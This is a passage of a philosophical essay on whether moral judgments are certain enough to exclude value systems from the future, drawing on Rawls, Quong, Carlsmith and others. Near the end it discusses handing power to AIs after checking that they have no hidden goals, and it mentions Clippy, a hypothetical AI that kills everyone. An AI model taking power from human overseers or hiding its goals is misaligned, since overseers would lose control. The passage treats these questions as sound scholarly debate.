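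The judgment does worse when tested against hard cases. In the early nineteenth century, when North Carolina's laws made it very difficult to free a slave, Quakers there transferred hundreds of people to their church body's legal ownership so that nobody else could claim them. The Quakers let these people live almost as free people and helped many to leave the state. They owned people as property, and it's hard to think they were wrong to. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery. And if enslaving one person were the only way to save a billion others from slavery, many people would reluctantly do it.

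Instead of adding an exception for each case, we can better repair the judgment by denying that Islamic State's reason for thinking slavery permissible is good enough: "Conquering people who have a different religion does not make it permissible to buy and sell them." The Quakers and the emergency are not counterexamples, because in both cases something other than conquest would justify the ownership. Most readers will be surer of this judgment than of the old one. Unlike the exceptions for torture, this change keeps the most important denier, Islamic State, which gave conquest and religion as its grounds for slavery.

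### Killing people for their ancestry

"It is wrong to kill a people for their ancestry" contains no moralised term and seems at least as certain as any judgment about slavery. Emergencies don't provide counterexamples, because "for" specifies the reason for the killing. Someone who killed a population to stop a plague would not be killing them for their ancestry.

The word "merely" also gives deniers a way out. Nazism, which still has adherents, is the obvious candidate for a doctrine that permits killing people merely for their ancestry. German regulations of 1935 classed anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents as a Jew, whatever that person believed or did, and the Nazis murdered Edith Stein at Auschwitz even though she had become a Catholic nun. But the Nazis also called the Jews a threat. Two days after his speech to the SS officers, Himmler told party leaders that he had ordered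 the children killed too, so that they would not grow up to take revenge. Modern neo-Nazis make the same kind of excuse when they accuse Jews of plotting to replace white people. A neo-Nazi can therefore say that he would never kill anyone merely for having the wrong grandparents.

This excuse is weaker than the official's claim that dissenters deserve torture. Ancestry is the only reason anyone could have for thinking a newborn baby dangerous to Germany. If we reword the judgment as "a baby's ancestry does not make it permissible to kill the baby", Himmler has to either deny it or argue that the danger made the killing permissible and the ancestry was only evidence of the danger. He would probably argue the second, and the disagreement would then be about a factual claim for which there has never been any evidence.

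Another group of deniers consists of religious believers whom few people would think of excluding. In the first Book of Samuel, God orders Saul to kill every Amalekite, including infants, because the Amalekites had attacked Israel centuries earlier. The infants were connected to that attack only by descent. Many Christians and Jews read the story as a legend or as a command that no longer applies to anyone. But believers who take it literally, and who think that whatever God commands is right, have to say that this killing was right, even though they would be horrified if anybody did the same today.

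### Suffering without end

The last candidate is "it is wrong for anyone to create extreme suffering without end, whatever the victim did". Unlike most qualifiers, "whatever the victim did" broadens the judgment. The official can accept many condemnations of torture by saying that his victims deserve it, but he can't accept this one that way.

"Extreme", "suffering" and "without end" are descriptions, so the judgment passes the wording test. It also passes the denial test, because the traditional Christian doctrine of hell contradicts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, Augustine believed in a literal lake of fire in which the damned burn for ever, kept alive by a miracle. He thought only that they deserved it, not that it would correct them, deter anyone or protect the innocent. The doctrine still has official support. The Presbyterian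 Church in America, for example, teaches in a catechism that the wicked will suffer grievous torments of soul and body, without a break, for ever.

Other Christians disagree. Universalists think that God will eventually save everyone, some believe that the damned cease to exist, and C. S. Lewis wrote that the doors of hell are "locked on the inside", meaning that people stay there because they reject God. These milder views don't clearly contradict the judgment.

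The most natural argument for the judgment is that no crime is bad enough. Marilyn McCord Adams, a philosopher and Episcopal priest, criticised the traditional doctrine in *Hell and the God of Justice* (1975). She considered the principle of an eye for an eye, which requires a punishment to match the harm the offender caused. Humans can do each other only limited harm, so on this principle they can deserve only limited punishment. A tyrant who had a million people tortured for thirty years each would have to suffer for thirty million years to undergo everything they suffered. Even if justice somehow required a thousand times as much, his punishment would end after thirty billion years.

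### An offence against an infinite being

The classic reply is that a sin harms more than just its human victims. Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian, gave an extreme example. Suppose God has forbidden you to look in a certain direction, and it seems to you that one look would save the whole of creation from destruction. Anselm thought that looking would be so grave a sin that you could never make up for it. The reasoning is that God is infinitely great, so even the slightest offence against him is infinitely serious, and no finite punishment is enough. Aquinas later discussed the more ordinary comparison that killing a prince is worse than killing a private citizen, so an offence is more serious the greater the person it offends. Edwards's argument for damnation is similar.

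Even if one accepts the judgment about the prince, it shows only that the seriousness of an offence increases with the greatness of the one offended, not that it increases without limit. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep increasing but never reach 1. Seriousness might approach a ceiling in the same way, in which case an offence against an infinite being would be very serious but not infinitely so.

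A second objection is that guilt depends on the offender as well as the victim. If a young man with schizophrenia kills his mother because he believes she is an alien, he needs treatment, and his mother's greatness has little bearing on his guilt. People who offend God usually have only a vague idea of whom they are offending. Adams later asked how a finite being who acts in ignorance and illusion could deserve an infinite penalty. Many Augustinians accept the principle behind this objection when they say Adam's sin was especially bad because he had special advantages.

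The reply also makes it hard to distinguish between crimes. If God's greatness multiplies the seriousness of every sin by infinity, a small lie and a massacre are both infinitely serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a king who executes both jaywalkers and murderers, and tries to be fair by giving the jaywalkers a more humane execution. Defenders can answer that some parts of hell are hotter than others. Augustine said that unbaptised infants would receive the mildest condemnation, but even they would lose all happiness for ever.

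Another defense of endless punishment is that willing an evil is as bad as doing it, so a person who wants somebody to suffer for ever could deserve to suffer for ever himself. Adams imagines that Brown wants to torture Black for all eternity. He tortures him for thirty years, until Black dies, and is disappointed that it is over. She thinks Brown is very wicked, but not as wicked as if he had actually gone on for ever, because he would then have had to keep wanting it for ever.

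Another defence is that the damned go on sinning, so each new offence could earn a new finite punishment and the series would never end. Each punishment would then be proportionate to its offence. *Hell and the God of Justice* mentions a version in which people who keep offending God in small ways receive a succession of light penalties. But light penalties aren't extreme suffering, so someone who defends hell this way need not deny the judgment. To deny it, they would have to say that the damned keep committing terrible crimes, and it is hard to see how they could do that while being tormented in hell.

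In *An Anselmian Defense of Hell*, Haratine and Smith (2023) find in Anselm an argument that people ought to be as happy as they are just, which lets them avoid claiming that sins are infinitely serious. On this view, a thief gains some happiness from what he steals, and God restores order by taking away the happiness the thief had no right to. Punishment also makes him subject to God's will again, as a created being should be. This may explain why someone who never repents should never be happy. It does less to explain why he should be in agony, since his unhappiness should be proportionate to his injustice, and an ordinary thief's injustice is modest. *Divine Justice and Human Sin* (2017) also argues that eternal punishment can be proportionate, so philosophers of religion have not settled the question.

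The argument from proportion seems much stronger than the replies, at least to someone who doesn't already believe in hell. But it does not rule out endless punishment in every possible case. If the tyrant builds a machine that will torture a thousand people for ever and that nobody can switch off, then he deserves endless suffering himself on the principle of an eye for an eye. A reader who thinks that torturing him would still be wrong needs a different reason, such as that it would add another endless agony without helping anyone. McMahan says that people can deserve to suffer but can't deserve torture, and he admits in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that he has no principled account of where the upper limit on deserved suffering lies. One can be surer that there is a limit than of any theory about where it is, but the lack of a theory is a reason for some doubt.

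### Believing in hell and building one

A person who believes that God runs a hell may be appalled at the idea of people building one. Edwards wrote that Christians ought to love even the wicked in this life, because they can't know whom God hates. Many believers would add that vengeance belongs to God and isn't theirs to take.

These two reasons are not equally reassuring. Edwards expected the saints to learn in heaven whom God hated, and then to stop loving the damned. A prophet convinced that he already knew whom God hated would no longer have Edwards's reason for restraint. But someone who thinks that vengeance belongs only to God would still have a reason not to build a hell, however sure he was about who belonged in it.

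The infinite-offence argument is also weaker as a defence of a hell built by a human than of one built by God. The human's prisoners may have done dreadful things to other people, but the harm was finite. To justify endless punishment on Anselm's grounds, he would have to claim that God had appointed him to punish offences against God on his behalf. An atheist who wants to create a hell can't use the argument at all, and some of the Chinese participants in the survey by Althaus and colleagues were probably in this position.

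For these reasons, one can be more certain that people must not build a hell than that nobody deserves one. Suppose a woman gives a 1% chance to the claim that some people deserve endless agony. She thinks that if they do, there is a 5% chance that humans are permitted to inflict it, because courts convict innocent people and mercy is permissible. Her credence that building a hell as a punishment is permissible is then 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. Traditional believers should find the point about mercy easy to accept, because they think God saves many people who deserve hell. Adams notes that a just God would be obliged to damn people only if justice forbids treating anyone better than they deserve.

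"It is wrong for people to create extreme suffering without end" still faces a hard case, an endless version of McMahan's example about a billion people. If the only way to spare a billion people endless agony were to inflict it on one person, many would think that somebody should do so. The repair used for the slavery judgment also works here, giving "Nothing that a person has done makes it permissible for other people to make him suffer extremely for ever." This leaves open whether the suffering would be permissible in such an emergency, because the justification would not be what the victim had done. Anyone who wants to build a hell for the wicked still has to deny the revised judgment.

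But if the judgment covers only people and not God, it is harder to show that it passes the denial test. The Presbyterian catechism describes what God will do, and no well-known doctrine tells its followers to create a hell themselves. The remaining deniers are survey respondents, who agreed with a sentence on a screen and may not have meant it.

### The candidates compared

| Judgment | Hidden verdict | Who denies it | Hardest case | Remaining doubt |
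|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing someone only to amuse onlookers is wrong | None | Hedonistic act utilitarians, in principle | An enormous crowd of sadists | Whether utilitarianism is correct |
| Torture is always wrong | None, though "torture" is a thick term | McMahan, Steinhoff, utilitarians and many others | A ticking bomb, or the child in the hot car | Large, since most people accept some exception |
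| Owning people as property is wrong | None | Islamic State; many governments and churches in 1850 | The Quakers who owned people to protect them | Small once reworded to concern conquest and religion |
| Killing a people for their ancestry is wrong | None | Neo-Nazis, though most claim to be defending themselves; literal believers in the command about Amalek | A command from God | Very small for anyone who doubts that God gave such a command |
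| It is wrong for anyone to create extreme suffering without end, whatever the victim did | None | Traditional believers in hell; some survey respondents | One person's endless agony to spare a billion others | Whether the traditional doctrine is true; much smaller if the judgment covers only punishment by people |

The judgments about slavery, ancestry and endless suffering come closest to escaping the objection. Many peaceful people deny each of them when it applies to God or the distant past. Leviticus allows the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring nations, so someone who thinks God gave this permission will deny that slavery has always been wrong. Someone who takes the story of Saul literally will likewise deny the judgment about ancestry. A reader who thinks such a theology has any real chance of being true can't be near-certain of a judgment it contradicts. Restricting the judgments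 to what people may do now, on their own authority, makes them much more certain, but it also removes nearly all of these deniers. The people who still deny them differ from one judgment to the next.

A judgment about slavery can still exclude the values of Islamic State. The group published its reasons for enslaving people and acted on them, and the judgment "conquering people who have a different religion does not make it permissible to buy and sell them" directly contradicts those reasons. The group can't accept this judgment and still defend its practice by claiming self-defence or that the enslaved deserve it. If it says that God authorises the practice today, it is still claiming that Muslims may buy and sell the people they conquer, for the reason that the judgment rejects. This is the best candidate for a judgment that is both near-certain and contentful.

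The best case against it is historical. For thousands of years most societies thought it normal to enslave conquered people, and those who did so were often as sure of themselves as Thornwell was. A modern reader's feeling of certainty is therefore weak evidence on its own. Better evidence is that the people who approved of slavery so often had a stake in it. That seems enough to make the judgment much more credible than its rival, though it can't show exactly how close to 1 her credence should be.

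The judgment about ancestry may be even more certain, since there is almost no case for killing a baby because of its grandparents. Its weakness is that neo-Nazis can usually accept it and justify the killing as self-defence instead. A designer might answer that she doesn't have to believe them, because a doctrine on which newborn babies are dangerous plainly makes their ancestry the reason for killing them. She would then be excluding people for a belief that she attributes to them and they would deny.

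The case for the judgment about endless suffering is that it concerns the worst thing anyone could do and denies the usual excuse, that the victims deserve it. The argument from proportion supports the judgment, and the main reply to that argument wouldn't justify a human in building a hell. However, some of the most careful Christian thinkers believed that people can deserve endless torment, and a reader who respects their judgment on other questions may hesitate to be 99.99% sure they were wrong. She can avoid that disagreement by condemning only hells that people build, but then she can no longer name a doctrine that contradicts her judgment.

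## Whether exclusion needs near-certainty

Premise 1 of the triviality objection allows only near-certain judgments to exclude a value system permanently. A reader might be 99% sure of the judgments about slavery or endless suffering, but not 99.99% sure, and under this premise that would not be enough. People act on much weaker convictions in other serious matters. A surgeon operates when she thinks the operation will probably help, and governments have gone to war with less confidence than that. It isn't obvious why excluding a value system should require near-certainty.

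### A break-even rule

Suppose that somebody is deciding whether to exclude a value system because of a moral judgment. Let *p* be her credence that the judgment is right. Let *H* be the harm that excluding averts if the judgment is right, and *V* the value that excluding destroys if the judgment is wrong. The expected benefit of excluding is *pH*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*V*. The benefit is larger when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*V*, which rearranges to:

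*p* > *V*/(*V* + *H*)

The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other:

- If *V* = *H*, she should exclude at any credence above 0.5.
- If *V* = 99*H*, she needs a credence above 0.99.
- If *H* = 9*V*, a credence just above 0.1 is enough, so she would exclude people who she thinks are probably right.

For the threshold to reach 0.9999, a mistaken exclusion would have to be 9,999 times as bad as a mistaken inclusion, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Suppose her credence that the official's torture of dissenters is unjustified is only 0.97. She should still exclude him unless mistakenly excluding him would be more than about 32 times as bad as mistakenly including him. Most people think criminal courts set a demanding standard, but William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer implies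 a threshold of only 10/11, or about 0.91.

*V* could be very large in some cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct moral view might belong to a tiny minority, and barring that minority might lose most of the future's potential value. But *H* could be just as large if the group would fill its galaxies with prisons.

The low thresholds are more troubling. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 15% chance that farming animals for food is a grave wrong, and that if it is, farming them across the galaxy would be nine times as bad as wrongly barring everyone who approves of it. Under the rule, she should bar these people, who make up most of humanity. Many people will think this is wrong even if her numbers are right, just as it would be wrong to jail a man who is 15% likely to be a murderer, however terrible murder is.

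The demand for near-certainty assumes either that wrongful exclusion is far worse than wrongful inclusion, or that nobody may exclude people's values merely because the expected value of doing so is positive. The second assumption is a plausible moral judgment about legitimacy, but it is contested, since most consequentialists would deny it.

### Reasons to keep the bar high

Permanence, the usual reason for caution, raises the threshold for exclusion only when exclusion is harder to undo than inclusion. An exclusion that nobody can reverse does damage for as long as the future lasts, which makes *V* enormous, but permanent inclusion can make *H* enormous too. If the official gets a galaxy that nobody else can enter, his prisons may last as long as his exclusion would have. Multiplying both *V* and *H* by a million leaves the threshold unchanged. Exclusion would be harder to undo if, for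 example, others could still close the prisons in a century but could not revive a doctrine whose last believers had died.

The person deciding is also likely to overestimate *p*, particularly if she will inherit the excluded group's resources. Suppose people in her position who report a credence of 0.99 are right only 80% of the time. Others should then treat her 0.99 as about 0.8, and if the break-even point is 0.9, they should require her to report a much higher credence. So a stated requirement of 0.9999 could make sense even when the break-even point is far lower.

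In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) mentions this bias and the corrupting effect of power as reasons not to seize power in order to work out what to do with it. Someone who takes over the world to find out whether doing so is right may already have done wrong by the time he gets the answer. But requiring a high level of reported confidence mostly stops people who admit their doubts. Thornwell, who was sure that the abolitionists were enemies of order, would easily have met that requirement. Giving the decision to people who gain nothing from it would help more.

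If one group can use a low bar for exclusion, so can every other group. Suppose five groups of equal size each think it 60% likely that the other four have badly wrong values, and each thinks that wrongly excluding a group is as bad as wrongly including one. By the break-even rule, each should exclude the others, and the result depends on who acts first. All five might prefer an agreement that no group excludes another unless it is at least 99.99% sure that the other's values are badly wrong. Carlsmith similarly warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for coercion, the more they are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values.

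This seems to me the best argument for a high bar, but it works only among groups that are honest about their doubts. Fanatics would sincerely report a credence of 0.9999, and outsiders can't check what someone's credence is. It is much easier to check whether someone has tortured a prisoner, which suggests basing the agreement on conduct instead.

### Forbidding the act and leaving the share

A ban on torturing unwilling victims would let the official keep his star system, his cathedral and his doctrine. He could still preach that dissenters deserve agony, but he could not inflict it on them. The ban would be worth little unless he also had to let them leave.

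If a ban is available, excluding him can require a much higher credence. Suppose that *V* = *H*, so that without a ban, excluding him would need a credence above 0.5. Suppose also that a well-enforced ban averts 95% of the harm and, if the judgment is wrong, loses only a tenth of the value that excluding him would lose. The ban then needs a credence above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.095. Moving from the ban to exclusion averts the last 5% of the harm but, if the judgment is wrong, loses the remaining 90% of the value, so that step needs a credence above 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95. If the ban averts 99.9% of the harm, the extra step needs about 0.999.

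These figures are invented, but they show that premise 1 is close to the truth when a milder measure would already prevent nearly all the harm. Excluding people then needs near-certainty. The objector can keep his premise in those cases, but it matters much less, because a judgment that is far from certain is enough to justify stopping the torture. If nobody can enforce a ban across interstellar distances, more of the harm remains, and exclusion needs less certainty.

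Carlsmith's essay defends something like this division between what people value and what they do to each other. He contrasts Clippy, an imaginary AI that kills everyone and turns the universe into paperclips, with a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who merely spend their own money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. By ordinary liberal standards, the sect does nothing wrong, just as neighbours who collect stamps or listen to noise music do nothing wrong. He calls a wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference".

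People's freedom to do as they like in their own backyards has limits. Nobody may torture a child at home, even in private, and Carlsmith thinks that once people can create suffering digital minds on a home computer, nobody may abuse those either. He distinguishes sadists who want private torture chambers, and people who demand to own suffering slaves, from the paperclip collectors, because the victims have boundaries of their own even on someone else's property.

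He then makes the case harder by supposing that the sect grows so rich and influential, by entirely fair means, that most of the future's resources will go to paperclips. Everyone else still has a secure and very large backyard. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but that stopping it would be more like racing another country to uninhabited land than like resisting an invasion, and would not justify the same kinds of force.

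The break-even rule does not make this distinction. If *H* includes every good thing that a group's resources might otherwise have produced, the rule lets anyone who dislikes paperclips exclude the collectors at quite a low credence. Limiting *H* to harm done to others would protect the collectors, but a total utilitarian would object that filling a galaxy with paperclips loses as much value as destroying a galaxy full of happy people. Carlsmith admits that his liberalism is not a "neutral arbiter".

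It also has to specify which boundaries count. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that sexually abusing a child is hard to distinguish by boundaries alone from making a child go to school or get vaccinated. In practice, people distinguish them by harm, and they disagree bitterly about what counts as harm.

The phrase "unwilling victim" raises the same problem. Windham knew that the bull was unwilling, but he didn't think that was a reason to stop the fun. A ban that protects only human beings would let someone fill a galaxy with factory farms, but extending it to animals overrides the values of billions of people. Banning acts therefore still requires contested judgments about whose suffering matters. It does make mistakes in those judgments less harmful, since a person who loses one practice keeps nearly everything else.

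### Rawls, Quong and the unreasonable

Political philosophers have their own version of the exclusion criterion. John Rawls argued that a just society must be acceptable to people with very different but reasonable religions and philosophies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he recognised that some doctrines reject democratic freedoms, and wrote that society has the practical task of containing them "like war and disease".

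Rawls never specified what containing unreasonable doctrines involves. In *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, Pennanen distinguishes three policies. The state might decline to argue with them, suppress them when they pose a clear and imminent danger, or act early to stop them from spreading. Most readers attribute something like the second policy to Rawls, who thought that suppressing even subversive political speech always partly suspends democracy.

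Jonathan Quong defends early action. On his definition, people are unreasonable if they reject any of the following, or refuse to let these ideas take priority in their practical reasoning:

- Society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit.
- Citizens are free and equal.
- Free people will go on disagreeing reasonably about how to live.

Quong's test mainly denies unreasonable people a say in what rights citizens have, by not counting their objections. They remain citizens and keep the general rights and benefits that others have, but he thinks those rights do not protect the pursuit of unreasonable aims. For example, he told Richard Marshall in the interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing.

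The word "reasonable" has the same problem as "gratuitous". If reasonable people are by definition those who accept basic liberal ideas, then "no reasonable person rejects basic liberal ideas" is certain, but it excludes only people the definition already excludes. Someone who is sure of that sentence could easily think she had learned something about theocrats. To exclude a theocrat, she needs the premise that citizens are free and equal, which the theocrat denies.

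Quong acknowledged to Marshall that his project assumes fairly liberal premises and does not try to justify liberalism to people who reject them. That is a coherent aim for a theory of how liberals should treat each other, and he may be right that every justification has to start from some premises. But the theory gives the theocrat no reason to accept his own exclusion, and gives a liberal no extra reason to be certain that the theocrat is wrong.

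Stephen Douglas's position on American slavery is a good test. In the 1850s Douglas wanted to keep the peace by letting the voters of each territory decide whether to allow slavery, so that national politics could avoid the moral question. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which has the same title, Michael Sandel asks how a political liberal can oppose slavery without relying on the kind of full moral view that Rawls asks people to set aside. A Rawlsian can answer that slavery plainly contradicts the idea that citizens are free and equal. But many of Douglas's contemporaries denied that black people could be citizens at all, so this answer relies on the very judgment they rejected.

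Once "reasonable" is given a definite meaning, the test may exclude too many people. Pennanen cites Martha Nussbaum's argument that Rawls's theoretical standards would make many religious doctrines unreasonable even though their followers treat other citizens with respect. The test also counts both sides of some grave disagreements as reasonable. According to *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, Quong accepts that a range of positions on abortion are reasonable. Someone who believes that abortion kills an innocent child must therefore share power with people who she thinks permit mass killing. She may be right to share it, but the test clearly doesn't exclude the values that would have the worst consequences if her view of abortion is correct.

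Matt Sleat, whom Pennanen also discusses, accepts that people dividing a cake fairly can ignore a guest who wants all of it. That explains why the guest doesn't get to choose the rule, but Sleat doubts that it explains what entitles the others to force their rule on him. It does even less to justify giving him no cake, as a full exclusion criterion would.

Excluding people to contain the harm they might do may also increase that harm, if exclusion makes them more extreme and they can still do damage. Pennanen draws here on Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation, the tendency of people to become more extreme when they discuss an issue only with those who agree with them.

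### A floor that people can check

One might hope to avoid words like "reasonable" by choosing measurable standards. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose something of this kind for training AI systems. They argue that an AI should pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It should not simply reflect the values of whichever population it serves. Developers could adapt its language, manners and advice to local values, but only if it still met these standards.

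Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that this would exclude some people's values. They cite estimates that roughly 30% of the world's adults believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and surveys suggesting that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. They also mention caste segregation and wife-beating. They think developers should openly override such values instead of pretending to represent everyone.

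Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that the floor is itself Western by pointing to external benchmarks. People can check accuracy against the world, competence against results, and honesty against what the system represents as true. Lawfulness means that officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, whatever the rules contain. Kazeev and Phan admit that caring about such benchmarks is a choice rooted in a tradition, but they argue that the benchmarks do not depend on what any population prefers.

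This is a fair defence of the four standards, but they don't seem to rule out the values that Kazeev and Phan most want to override. An official could apply a caste code with perfect consistency, describe it truthfully and administer it competently. By Kazeev and Phan's count, consensual sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries, and the lawfulness standard wouldn't rule out punishing it there. The accuracy standard rules out some physical punishment, because some parents hit their children in the false belief that it does them good, but it doesn't rule out hitting a disobedient child because the parent thinks the child deserves it.

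Kazeev and Phan say that people may legitimately disagree about a value when no external benchmark makes one side correct and neither side violates the floor. Taken literally, this criterion would make caste segregation a legitimate option. They obviously don't want this, so they must be relying on a further judgment that segregation is wrong. Most of their readers will share that judgment, but it doesn't come from any of the benchmarks.

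The proposal does have two features that an exclusion criterion lacks. It restricts what a machine will help with but takes nothing from the people who hold the overridden values. Kazeev and Phan also want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that the communities it affects can challenge it. The next version could then correct a mistake about parents or castes that might otherwise last a million years.

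### Leaving the decision to later

If exclusion is so dangerous because it is permanent, people could postpone making it permanent. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer and former visiting scholar at Forethought, proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments. He would hand over power only after strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals, reason well about philosophy, and do not want to lock in their current values. Under this plan, nobody alive today has to certify that the official's doctrine is wrong for ever.

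He considers the objection that handing over power is irreversible. He replies that leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, since humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. If the handover comes early, he would ideally include a legal process, like a constitutional convention, that let humans take back control.

That safeguard is hard to reconcile with his case for the handover. He argues that letting humans veto the decisions of much wiser AIs would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If the AIs are that much wiser, humans who take back control will probably make things worse, and if they are not, the handover came too soon. The safeguard makes most sense while nobody is sure which is true.

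Someone must also decide which AIs are good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests, as one option, asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. The official would rather ask his theologians, because he thinks most philosophers are wrong about damnation. As with Ann and Beth, people's views about who judges well depend on their views about the disputed questions. If there are no objective moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to pursue a compromise between "reasonable" moral values, so the AIs would have to decide whose values count as reasonable.

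Waiting is not neutral either. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argued against giving AIs with different values a share of the universe now, because humans could do so later if careful reflection showed that it was right. Carlsmith replied that the programmers of a powerful AI could use the same argument to keep everything for themselves until they had worked out whether sharing with the rest of humanity was right. Wei Dai answered that the rest of humanity would not trust them to do this, and that small groups trying to solve morality by themselves have a poor record. He later added that many apparently idealistic people have refused to give up power once they had it.

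A temporary exclusion can be much easier to justify than a permanent one. Suppose that *V* = 99*H*, so that a permanent exclusion needs a credence above 0.99. A century-long suspension might lose only a thousandth of *V*, because the group could carry out most of its plans afterwards. But it might prevent all of *H* if the group would otherwise launch probes that nobody could ever catch, and if people will know by the end of the century whether to lift the suspension. The threshold then falls to 0.099/(0.099 + 1), or about 0.09.

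A threshold that low would let almost any frightened majority suspend almost anyone, so the arguments about bias and rivals apply to temporary exclusions too. It would help if a suspension lapsed automatically unless people with nothing to gain from the suspension voted to renew it. They would also need to hold the suspended group's share in trust, because lifting the suspension would give the group nothing back if others had already settled its galaxies.
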